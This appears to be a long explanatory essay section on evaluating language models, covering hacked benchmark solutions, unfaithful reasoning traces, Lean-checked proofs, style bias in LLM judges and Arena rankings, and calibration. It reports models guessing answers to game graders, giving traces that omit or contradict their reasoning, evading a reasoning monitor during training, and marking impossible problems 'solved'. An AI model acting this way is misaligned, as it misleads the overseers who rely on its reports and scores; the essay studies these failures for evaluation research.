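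Checking a derivation for mistakes differs from checking it for hacks. *PhysElite* (2026), a set of olympiad-level physics problems, scores each step of a derivation 1, 0.5 or 0 for correctness. A carefully executed search for the answer could still score well. When Ren and colleagues tried a step checker as a hack detector, it passed 15 per cent of the hacked solutions and flagged 53 per cent of the clean ones, mostly for small errors.

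Solutions that reach the right answer fairly often contain reasoning errors. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 contained a real error in the reasoning. Eight language models then looked for errors with and without the reference answer. The reference answer helped them spot bad reasoning behind wrong answers, but there was no sign that it helped with the 24 flawed solutions that reached the right answer. Graders given the answer seem to check the conclusion more than the argument.

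### Is numerical search cheating?

It seems odd to call numerical search a hack, since scientists and mathematicians often use it to find answers. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a question gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied groups of primes until the product matched.

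Ren and colleagues classify this as a hack because the problem was meant to test number theory and the model checked only that its candidate had the right product. But every whole number has exactly one factorisation into primes, so a set of primes with the right product must be the only correct answer. By their third question, this solution should count as sound. A wrong set of primes would have given a different product, whereas a wrong formula for the sequence could fit the first ten terms and fail later.

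The objection is therefore right about this example, but it justifies few of the credited answers. In the four models for which Ren and colleagues give a breakdown, numerical search made up only 3 to 11 per cent of hacks, while guessed formulas and guessed answers made up 66 to 80 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.7, numerical search and enumeration of candidates together made up 15 per cent of hacks. If we accept all of these as legitimate and assume that credited hacks have the same mix, the model's share of hacked answers falls from 21.2 to about 18 per cent, and its derivation-adjusted accuracy rises from 33.1 to about 34.4 per cent. These figures are rough because the detector is poor at telling one kind of shortcut from another, but the correction is small.

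### What a trace can leave out

Experts and detectors can judge only what a model writes, and a model may not write down how it reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether Lota in Chile is larger than Buffalo in New York, and whether Buffalo is larger than Lota. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions and backed each with a plausible argument. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered yes to both versions of a question about which of two films came out first, and gave one film a different release date each time to support its answer.

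The ten models did this consistently on 3.2 to 19.6 per cent of 7,400 pairs. Each argument can look sound on its own, so a reader who sees only one cannot detect the problem. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a change of wording may make a model recall different facts, in which case the trace could accurately describe its reasoning. But they also found signs of a bias towards yes or no inside the models before the reasoning began.

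Researchers found that models sometimes take "unfaithful shortcuts" on problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. The model reaches the right answer through a clearly illogical step and does not acknowledge it. An attentive reader can catch these shortcuts because the illogical step appears in the written solution.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, but training could produce the same problem in newer ones. Yeadon and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who monitored models' reasoning during training. When a model was under pressure to satisfy the monitor, it produced reasoning that evaded it. If training discourages a model from writing about shortcuts, a trace that mentions none is weak evidence that the model took none, and a detector like the one Ren and colleagues built would miss any shortcuts the trace omits.

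Traces can also reveal more than the final answer. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave models mechanics problems that one changed value or assumption had made physically impossible. Three recent models failed to reject the problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model pointed out the flaw and solved a corrected version, but still gave the original problem a final status of "solved".

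### Proofs that a program checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The author writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before. This check does not depend on a reader's judgment, so a proof cannot pass by being long, fluent or confidently worded. de Moura (2026) writes in *Lean* that other programs can also check the proof independently.

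AI systems produced many such proofs in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results that an internal version of its Astra model had found on ten long-standing open problems. All ten came with Lean proofs, and Quartz (2026) reported that none contained a "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean. AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom, has solved some open research problems on its own in about 24 hours, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). In September, OpenAI released a formal proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

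Memory cannot explain these results either, since nobody had solved the problems before. The systems may have tried many steps until a proof passed, but random steps would almost never produce a long proof that passes. Nwadike and colleagues count a search guided by the problem as reasoning.

The kernel does not check whether the formal theorem means the same as the original question, so people still have to compare the two. A proof also shows that a system can solve one problem, not how often it succeeds. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

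In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models write and repair proofs in a simple logical language, and a program checked the proofs. OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini had a reported score of 99.5 per cent on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. On one of the proof-writing tasks it scored 6 per cent, while the related model o3 scored 22 per cent. The two tests demand different things, since a single formal slip can spoil a proof, but o4-mini's AIME score did not predict how well it could write proofs. Models also often used a step in a proof that they rejected when they were given the same step on its own.

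### Unpublished calculations in physics

Physics has no equivalent of Lean in general use, but a test can use questions whose answers are new and too specific to guess. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly with web search and 46 without it. Several of its answers looked wrong until the specialists found errors in their own solutions.

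Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers, so in principle a model could have earned a mark with a flawed derivation. But the usual shortcuts would not have helped much, because there were no options to compare and the answers were mostly long decimals or sequences of numbers. Remembering a published formula was not always enough either. One problem requires a property of a black hole in four dimensions, and a published paper solves the five-dimensional case. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the answer wrong. Astra's score fell only slightly without web search, which suggests that it had memorised much of the literature, but it still had to adapt what it remembered.

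These results show that the best models can reason through hard problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, since answer-style cues cannot account for a checked proof of an open problem or for 49 correct calculations. The evidence is less conclusive for weaker models such as GLM 5.3, which solved 21 of the same 50 problems with web search. Law, history and psychology have no proof checker and few answers that are both exact and hard to guess. They also lost the most questions when Chandak and colleagues selected those suitable for free-form answers.

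The results also don't show how a capable model chooses its answers on a multiple-choice test. A model that can derive an answer may still choose the option that stands out if that is easier. Question writers can make such shortcuts less effective. Ren and colleagues found hacks in 42 per cent of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but in only 16 per cent of solutions on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark. They cautiously suggest that PHYBench's symbolic formulas are harder to guess and check than whole numbers.

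Bad grading can also hide ability. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined answers that had been marked wrong on two benchmarks. Of 98 such answers on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, 86 were marked wrong because of faults in the benchmark and only 8 because of the model's mistakes. Of 74 on a benchmark called PRISM-Physics, 48 were grading mistakes, 26 were faults in the benchmark and none were the model's mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues found that 16 of the 99 reference answers they checked in Humanity's Last Exam were incorrect or physically impossible. Hacked solutions can inflate a score on that benchmark and wrong reference answers can lower it, and the two errors need not cancel out.

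## Separating style from substance when answers are judged

Answer matching needs a reference answer, but many chatbot requests, such as writing a letter to a landlord or explaining a diagnosis to a patient, have no single right answer. In benchmarks for such tasks, a person or an LLM judge (a language model that grades or compares other models' answers) picks the better of two answers. An answer may then win because it is long or neatly formatted.

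The best-known benchmark of this kind began at UC Berkeley as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. Visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto use an LLM judge instead, which is faster and cheaper.

### From votes to a score

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking from paired comparisons, turns the votes into a score. It gives each AI model a strength, and the gap between two strengths determines how often one beats the other:

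log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. If the gap is 0, each model wins half the time. If the gap is 1, the stronger model wins 73 per cent of the time, and if it is 2, 88 per cent. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that were never compared directly if both were compared with the same other models.

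This is a logistic regression, the same kind of classifier that Namjoo and colleagues trained on wording. The resulting strength measures how often voters prefer a model's answers, for whatever reason.

### Adding style to the model

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, added a term for style:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + weight × style difference

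The program estimates both the weight and the strengths from the votes. To measure the style difference for length, LMSYS divides the gap between the two answers' lengths by their sum, then normalises the result. Before normalising, answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02.

In an invented example, models A and B meet 400 times, and A usually writes more:

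| | Votes | Wins for A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 300 | 210 (70%) | 0.85 |
| B's answer is longer | 100 | 50 (50%) | 0 |
| All votes | 400 | 260 (65%) | 0.62 |

For simplicity, let the style difference be +1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is. The strength gap plus the weight must then equal 0.85, and the gap minus the weight must equal 0, so both are about 0.42. At equal length, A would win 60 per cent of the votes, so adjusting for length shrinks its lead from 65–35 to 60–40. These votes can separate length from strength only because B sometimes wrote the longer answer.

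LMSYS controlled for answer length and the use of headers, bold text and lists. With these controls, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The weight on length was 0.249, and none of the formatting weights exceeded 0.031.

When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the weight on lists then included part of the effect of length. The weight on length can likewise include part of the effect of anything correlated with length, including quality.

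A 2025 extension, Arena's *Sentiment Control*, added controls for emoji and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. With the new controls, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick moved down and Claude 3.7 moved up.

### Where these controls stand in 2026

Arena still uses style control and publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. Arena's *FAQ* gives the ease of adding style-control terms as one reason for using Bradley–Terry. However, the right correction depends on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking went back to plain Bradley–Terry in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

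Arena also uses the method for biases unrelated to style. In May 2026 it began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary conversations. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each bias. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes controls for length, formatting and loading time on a similar leaderboard run by Scale AI.

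The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval compresses the difference in length between answers, so that a very large gap counts only slightly more than a large one. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) lists AlpacaEval among the major benchmarks that use LLM judges, and cites length control as a correction that evaluators apply after the judging.

### Rewriting an answer and judging it again

Style control can only use the style differences already present in models' answers. An experimenter can instead rewrite an answer in another style without changing its content, then have it judged again.

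*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. The researchers took one model's answers to Arena-Hard-Auto, had GPT-4o mini rewrite them in several styles without changing or removing any factual claim, and recalculated the model's score. For comparison, they also changed one important fact in each original answer by hand. GPT-4o mini also judged the answers.

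| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As concise as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The judge penalised sarcasm far more than errors. It may have failed to detect the errors rather than given them little weight, since a small model from 2024 could easily miss one false statement in a long answer. The concise versions may also have lost useful explanation even if they kept every fact.

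Feuer and colleagues also had four judges rate answers overall and on five criteria. Across the models they tested, style ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with overall ratings, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. They conclude that judges give style far more weight than the other criteria. But a judge's overall preference for an answer could also raise its rating of that answer's style.

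Between April and June 2025, Soumik tested newer judges with more careful controls. For each of 50 questions, the judges compared two versions of the same answer, one with headings, bullet points and bold text and the other in plain prose. They saw each pair in both orders and could call a tie, which was the correct verdict. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose the formatted version. A second set of pairs compared a short answer with a version padded with filler.

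| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

The order of the answers hardly mattered, with a bias of at most 0.04. The judges' preference for formatting seems stronger than people's. On 30 of the pairs, two human readers chose the formatted version 57 per cent of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. This comparison is weak, because one of the readers was Soumik and the two agreed on only 53 per cent of the pairs.

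### Attempts to make judges fairer

Soumik compared nine judging procedures, one of which simply asked for a verdict. The most useful alternatives were asking the judge to reason step by step first, and a combined procedure in which the judge reasons, scores five criteria, and then repeats the process with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts disagree, the result is a tie. The table shows how often the verdict matched the human label on two benchmarks, MT-Bench, which contains ordinary requests, and LLMBar, which pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially appealing one.

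| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

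The combined procedure improved three judges' results on MT-Bench but worsened three judges' results on LLMBar. Ties explain much of this difference. People called 24 per cent of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called only 4 per cent ties when asked plainly and 16 per cent under the combined procedure. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie lowers the judge's score. Claude's gain on MT-Bench has a different cause, since it called fewer ties under the combined procedure.

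The combined procedure did little to reduce the judges' bias toward style. Claude's preference for formatting rose from 0.68 to 0.73, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.76 to 0.74. Claude and GPT-4o also began to favour padded answers, with scores of 0.14 and 0.28. A judge can therefore agree with people more often and still be influenced by style, perhaps because the people who supplied the labels also liked long answers. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for formatting more, to 0.49 for Claude and 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most of the bias remained.

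### Can controlling for style remove real quality?

The main objection to style control is that good answers often differ from bad ones in style as well as substance. An answer that shows its working is longer than one that doesn't, and it is also more likely to be right. LMSYS, which gives this example, acknowledges the problem. In the invented contest above, A's original 65 per cent would be the right figure if its longer answers won because voters found their explanations useful, whereas the corrected 60 would be right if voters simply liked length. The votes are the same in both cases, so the regression cannot show which figure is right.

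Soumik found that three of the five judges favoured padding, which is a bias. But when Soumik cut complete answers to about 40 per cent of their length, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88 per cent of the time. A weight on length estimated from ordinary votes mixes the bias towards padding with the justified preference for complete answers.

Formatting and tone are also hard to separate from substance. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the formatted version of every mathematics answer, but for creative writing their preference for formatting was 0.00 and 0.25, respectively. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read. On Arena, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time. Arena suspects that this is because some users ask the chatbot to insult them, which would make the tone part of what they asked for.

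Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, measured how far style and content overlap in 20,759 essays by American school students. Human graders had scored the essays from 1 to 6. Kunievsky and Pertusi represented each essay's content by an embedding and its style by 355 measures of grammar, vocabulary and cohesion. They then trained models to predict the scores and calculated R², the share of the variation in scores that each model explains:

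| What the model sees | Students from poorer families | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Content only | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Style only | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.764 |

For the students in the last column, adding content to style raises R² by only 0.014, from 0.75 to 0.764. Style also explains the other 0.646 of the 0.66 that content explains, or 98 per cent. The figure for poorer students is almost the same. A statistician who controlled for style first would conclude that content hardly matters, even though it explains about two-thirds of the variation by itself.

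The overlap arises partly because embeddings also record grammar and word choice, and some of the style measures capture how ideas connect from one paragraph to the next. The 98 per cent therefore shows that these measures cannot separate ideas from expression, not that the two are nearly the same thing. The length and formatting counts on a leaderboard are even cruder measures.

Content played a much larger role when the essays were rewritten to control for style. Kunievsky and Pertusi had GPT-4o rewrite every essay at six levels of polish while keeping its arguments. Averaging each essay's scores across the six versions roughly evens out style, so the remaining differences should come from content. Students from better-off families had scored 0.67 points higher on average. By this method, content accounted for 69 per cent of that gap and style for 26 per cent, with the rest due to differences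 in how the two groups' essays were scored. These figures don't contradict the R² results, which concern variation among all essays rather than the gap between two groups. They show that content can matter a great deal even when it adds almost nothing to a regression that already includes style.

Rewriting has its own weaknesses. A model trained on the original grades predicted the rewritten essays' scores, and no person graded them. Rewriting can also change content as well as style. One student wrote that projects designed by teachers would give students "the ability to learn over the summer", and the most polished version turned this into "a structured opportunity for summer learning". This added the idea of structure, which a grader might reward.

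Leaderboard rankings are best read both with and without style control. If voters like length for its own sake and longer answers also tend to be better, the uncontrolled score gives a wordy model too much credit and the controlled score gives it too little. Leading on both scores is stronger evidence of a better model than leading on only one, though unmeasured features of style may still affect both.

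### Judging emotions without watching the video

The over-control problem is especially hard to avoid in *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the EmoPrefer benchmark. In EmoPrefer, a person watches a video and chooses the better of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it, and an LLM judge has to predict that choice. Yang and colleagues tested several predictors on 1,625 pairs of descriptions written by seven systems. The scores are weighted F1, which is close to accuracy here, and guessing would give about 50.

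| Predictor | What it uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | Length of each description | 56.1 |
| Simple classifier | Length and the name of the system that wrote each one | 65.8 |
| Trained 7-billion-parameter judge | Text of the descriptions | 66.5 |
| Trained 7-billion-parameter judge | Text, 12 video frames and sound | 66.8 |

A classifier that had the systems' names, but not the descriptions or the video, did almost as well as the trained judges. The judges did not have the names, but the names are easy to infer from the text. A word-counting classifier identified the system from its description 99.5 per cent of the time, when chance would be 14.3 per cent. Knowing the system helps because some systems won 79 per cent of their comparisons and others only 32 per cent.

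Yang and colleagues tested what was left without these cues by training a scoring model with separate parts for length, system and content. A penalty kept the content part from correlating with length or with a system's win rate. The content part scored 50.5 on its own, while the same kind of model without the penalty scored 61.3.

The penalty may have removed more than style, so the result of 50.5 doesn't show that the descriptions contain no useful information about emotion. A system's win rate is close to its strength in the Bradley–Terry model. If one system usually describes emotions more accurately than another, its win rate partly reflects that accuracy, and a content score that isn't allowed to correlate with win rates loses that information. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove legitimate signs of quality.

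They also looked at 552 pairs in which the person had preferred the description from the system with the lower win rate. The trained judges scored only 20 to 42 on these, well below guessing, and usually picked the more successful system's description. Some of that drop comes from how the pairs were selected. Only one person labelled each pair, so pairs whose labels go against the trend are more likely to be mislabelled, and even a good judge would score lower on them.

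Comparing the last two rows of the table avoids both problems, since it removes nothing and uses every pair. Adding the video and sound raised the score by only 0.3 points and made no detectable difference on pairs of similar length. A score in the high 60s on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a judge checked the descriptions against the video. Giving the judge the wrong video would test this more directly, because its score would change if it relied on what the video showed.

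## Confident errors and why average calibration hides them

Average calibration can hide confident errors, just as an average score hid the EmoPrefer judges' failures on one group of pairs. A model's confidence can match its accuracy overall even when most of its answers to one kind of question are confidently wrong.

### What counts as a confident error

A confident error is a wrong answer that the model gives with a confidence of at least *t*, a threshold the investigator chooses. If *t* is 0.9, a model that chooses option A of the coat question with a probability of 0.97 makes a confident error.

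A perfectly calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers at 90 per cent confidence will still get about 100 of them wrong, so confident errors do not by themselves show bad calibration. The errors are a bigger problem if they are concentrated in one kind of question, because the stated confidence is then badly misleading for people who ask it.

Some researchers fit the threshold for certainty to the data. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took equal numbers of right and wrong answers and chose the threshold that minimised the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it. For one Mistral model, this threshold was a probability of about 0.5. "Certain" in that experiment therefore means that the model was more confident than it was in most of its errors, which is a much weaker standard than being nearly sure.

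### Three ways to read confidence

The confidence measure that takes the least computation is token probability, the probability the model gave to the words it wrote, which depends on wording as well as on the claim. A model may strongly favor one date but still divide its probability between several ways of starting the sentence. Simhi and colleagues had to skip openers such as "The" and "answer" to reach the token that carried the answer. Fluent text can also score highly whatever its content. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B gave its tokens an average probability of about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in incorrect ones, with heavy overlap. Even its refusals to answer had high probabilities. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) suggests that a model's final layer, where confidence is usually read, gives a poorer signal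 outside English because English dominates the training data.

A second way to measure confidence is to ask the model for an answer and the probability that it is right. This works even when the developer doesn't reveal token probabilities, but the stated probability can be far too high. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B for people's years of birth. Their results imply a typical gap of about 83 percentage points between its stated confidence and its accuracy at that confidence. When they used agreement between repeated answers to measure confidence instead, the gap was about 8 points.

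The third measure, agreement, is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. One version, semantic entropy, first groups the answers by meaning, so that different wordings of the same answer count as agreement. Agreement can mislead too, because a model that has learned a misconception may repeat it every time. It also barely changed when Akimitsu's red herrings lowered accuracy. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) therefore distinguishes confidence in a particular answer from the stability of a model's answers, which is not a probability of being right. If nine out of ten samples agree, someone still has to check how often answers with that much agreement are correct.

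### A perfect average that hides a bad group

In this invented case, a model gives 1,000 answers, all at 90 per cent confidence:

| | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group of questions | 100 | 45 | 55 | 45% |
| All other questions | 900 | 855 | 45 | 95% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. Here all the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 90 per cent. The calibration error is therefore zero, even though one tenth of the answers contains 55 of the 100 errors.

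Grouping loss measures what this summary misses. It is the variance of the true chance of being right among answers with the same confidence:

0.1 × (0.45 − 0.90)² + 0.9 × (0.95 − 0.90)² = 0.02025 + 0.00225 = 0.0225

The calculation assumes that all answers within a group have the same chance of being right. If they don't, the true grouping loss is higher, so an estimate based on a particular set of groups is a lower bound.

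Grouping loss is also part of the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The Brier score here is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09, and it has three parts:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

0.09 = 0 + 0.0225 + 0.0675

The irreducible part of the score comes from uncertainty that remains even when each answer has the right confidence. A quarter of the score comes from giving both groups the same confidence.

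### Using a decision tree to find the groups

Chen and colleagues looked for this problem in real models. They used a database of facts to write roughly 10,000 questions each on people's birth dates, business founders and the composers of musical pieces. On a sample of 5,000 birth dates, Mistral-7B's agreement-based confidence was close to its accuracy overall. When they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The models also tended to be more overconfident about obscure people and things than about popular ones.

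Finding those groups required someone to think of nationality and popularity. To find others automatically, the researchers used a decision tree:

1. Represent each question by an embedding taken from the language model's top layer.
2. Split the questions according to values in the embedding, choosing splits that reduce the squared error of the confidence scores.
3. Stop at eight groups and recalibrate each one separately.
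4. Test the result on questions that played no part in the first three steps.

They call this reconfidencing. The tree's groups varied more than the hand-made ones, and in some of them the model was underconfident. But the tree's groups have no names, so a person has to read the questions in each one to work out what they have in common.

The researchers compared reconfidencing with isotonic regression, an ordinary recalibration method that adjusts confidence scores without reversing the order of any two. The table shows grouping loss on the composer questions. The invented case above would score 4.5 on the same scale.

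| Model and confidence measure | Original | Ordinary recalibration | Reconfidencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, agreement | 4.67 | 8.83 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA-13B, agreement | 1.34 | 1.48 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B, agreement | 0.95 | 1.14 | 0.00 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, agreement | 1.27 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-7B, own statement | 2.10 | 2.10 | 1.36 |
| Mistral-7B, own statement | 9.55 | 9.13 | 0.89 |

Across all three kinds of question, ordinary recalibration raised the estimated grouping loss in 10 of 17 comparisons. It can't separate two answers that start with the same confidence, because it uses only their confidence scores. In the invented case it would change nothing, since 90 per cent is already the right average. It can also increase the grouping loss by giving answers with different old scores the same new score. Mathematically, it cannot reduce the true grouping loss, so the falls in the table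 probably come from errors in the estimates.

Reconfidencing always improved the Brier score, but sometimes only slightly. For Mistral-7B's answers about birth dates, with confidence measured by agreement, the score was 10.25 after ordinary recalibration and 10.21 after reconfidencing. The method also showed no advantage on open-ended questions, including those in TruthfulQA.

### Multicalibration

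Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy within every group on a list, at every level of confidence. If medical questions are one group, 80 per cent of the medical answers given 80 per cent confidence should be right. The method originally dealt with tables of data, where groups were defined by attributes such as sex and race. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to language models, where the groups are less obvious.

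They grouped prompts either by clustering the prompts' embeddings or by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or is ambiguous. The second method produces groups that people can understand, but it takes extra computation and depends on the quality of the model's annotations.

Groups can overlap, since a question about medical regulations belongs to both medicine and law. Correcting one group can therefore upset another, so the basic algorithm makes one correction at a time:

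1. For every group and confidence level, find the gap between confidence and accuracy. Square it and multiply by the share of answers affected.
2. Take the largest result and change the confidence of those answers to match their accuracy.
3. Repeat until all the remaining gaps are small.

Suppose the list in the invented case contains the bad group and the full set of questions. The algorithm first lowers the confidence on the bad group to 45 per cent, then raises the confidence on the rest to 95 per cent. The Brier score falls from 0.09 to 0.0675, a drop equal to the grouping loss.

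Multicalibration often improved only slightly on ordinary recalibration. On MMLU, the Brier score averaged 0.305 for the raw confidence of four small models, 0.228 after a simple rescaling that ignored groups, and 0.225 after an improved version of multicalibration. The basic multicalibration algorithm did worse than the simple rescaling, at 0.252, because it overfitted to chance patterns in small groups.

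### Tests on newer models

The choice of groups seems to matter a great deal. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) added groups based on Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces. They used a language model to label features of each trace, such as expressions of uncertainty, revisions of earlier claims and checks of individual steps.

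One of their examples closely resembles the invented case. After calibration by topic, answers about computer security with 70 to 80 per cent confidence had an average confidence of 76.1 per cent and an accuracy of 74.7 per cent. When the trace had considered several plausible answers, however, accuracy was only 50.0 per cent. For the other 53 answers it was 90.6 per cent. These figures imply that there were about 34 answers in the first group, and that they contained 17 of the 22 errors. The sample is small and the researchers chose it as an illustration, but their results on four full benchmarks point the same way. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better:

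| Groups used for recalibration | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All answers together | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Features of the trace | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and features of the trace | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Most of the improvement again comes from ordinary recalibration. Adding trace features to topics reduces the score by a further 4.5 to 15 per cent. On three of the four benchmarks, trace features alone do better than topics. Hedging in a trace can therefore be useful evidence about an answer, even though hedging in an answer option can be a misleading cue. The method assumes only that the trace's features predict errors, not that the trace is faithful. It also needs labelled answers to the kind of questions people will use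 it on.

In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) found similar problems without choosing groups in advance. They tested 12 base models, including Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models, on four datasets. Their method learned to place inputs close together when the model's confidence was wrong in the same direction. In 18 of the 48 model-dataset pairs, calibration error was at least 0.06 higher in the worst region than overall. Those regions contained 41 per cent of the test examples on average.

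The study also tested isotonic regression and temperature scaling, which uses a single adjustment to make all of a model's confidence scores more or less extreme. Both improved calibration overall but often worsened it for inputs where it had been good. In several model families, differences in calibration between input regions grew with model size. The study covers only base models, so it does not show how often these problems occur in the chatbots people use.

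### Errors made with certainty despite knowledge

A model can be confident and wrong because it has learned something false. Simhi and colleagues asked whether it can also be confident and wrong about something it knows. Their test had three stages:

1. Ask a trivia question six times, and keep it only if the model gives the right answer every time.
2. Ask it again after a different introduction, and keep it only if the answer is now wrong.
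3. Check whether the model's certainty in the wrong answer is above the fitted threshold.

The three measures of certainty were the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the errors in the second stage were above the certainty threshold. The models came from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families and had 7 to 27 billion parameters.

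One of the introductions casts some doubt on the result because it describes a weaker student, Bob, who needs only half marks and will "try his best", and it contains deliberate spelling mistakes. A model that answers wrongly here may be imitating Bob. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) addressed this objection by using 56 more natural introductions in its tests of certainty. Between 9 and 43 per cent of the errors were still above the threshold. Even a request for accuracy could cause an error. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt told it to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

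These percentages are shares of errors, and errors were uncommon. With natural introductions, models wrongly answered 4 to 11 per cent of the questions whose answers they knew. The Mistral base model made confident errors on roughly 1 per cent of the questions it knew in TriviaQA and 4 per cent in Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine.

To check that the models had the knowledge, the second study altered their internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers. This corrected 13 to 21 per cent of errors on known questions and 5 to 7 per cent of errors on questions the models had always failed. The difference supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, although most errors of both kinds remained.

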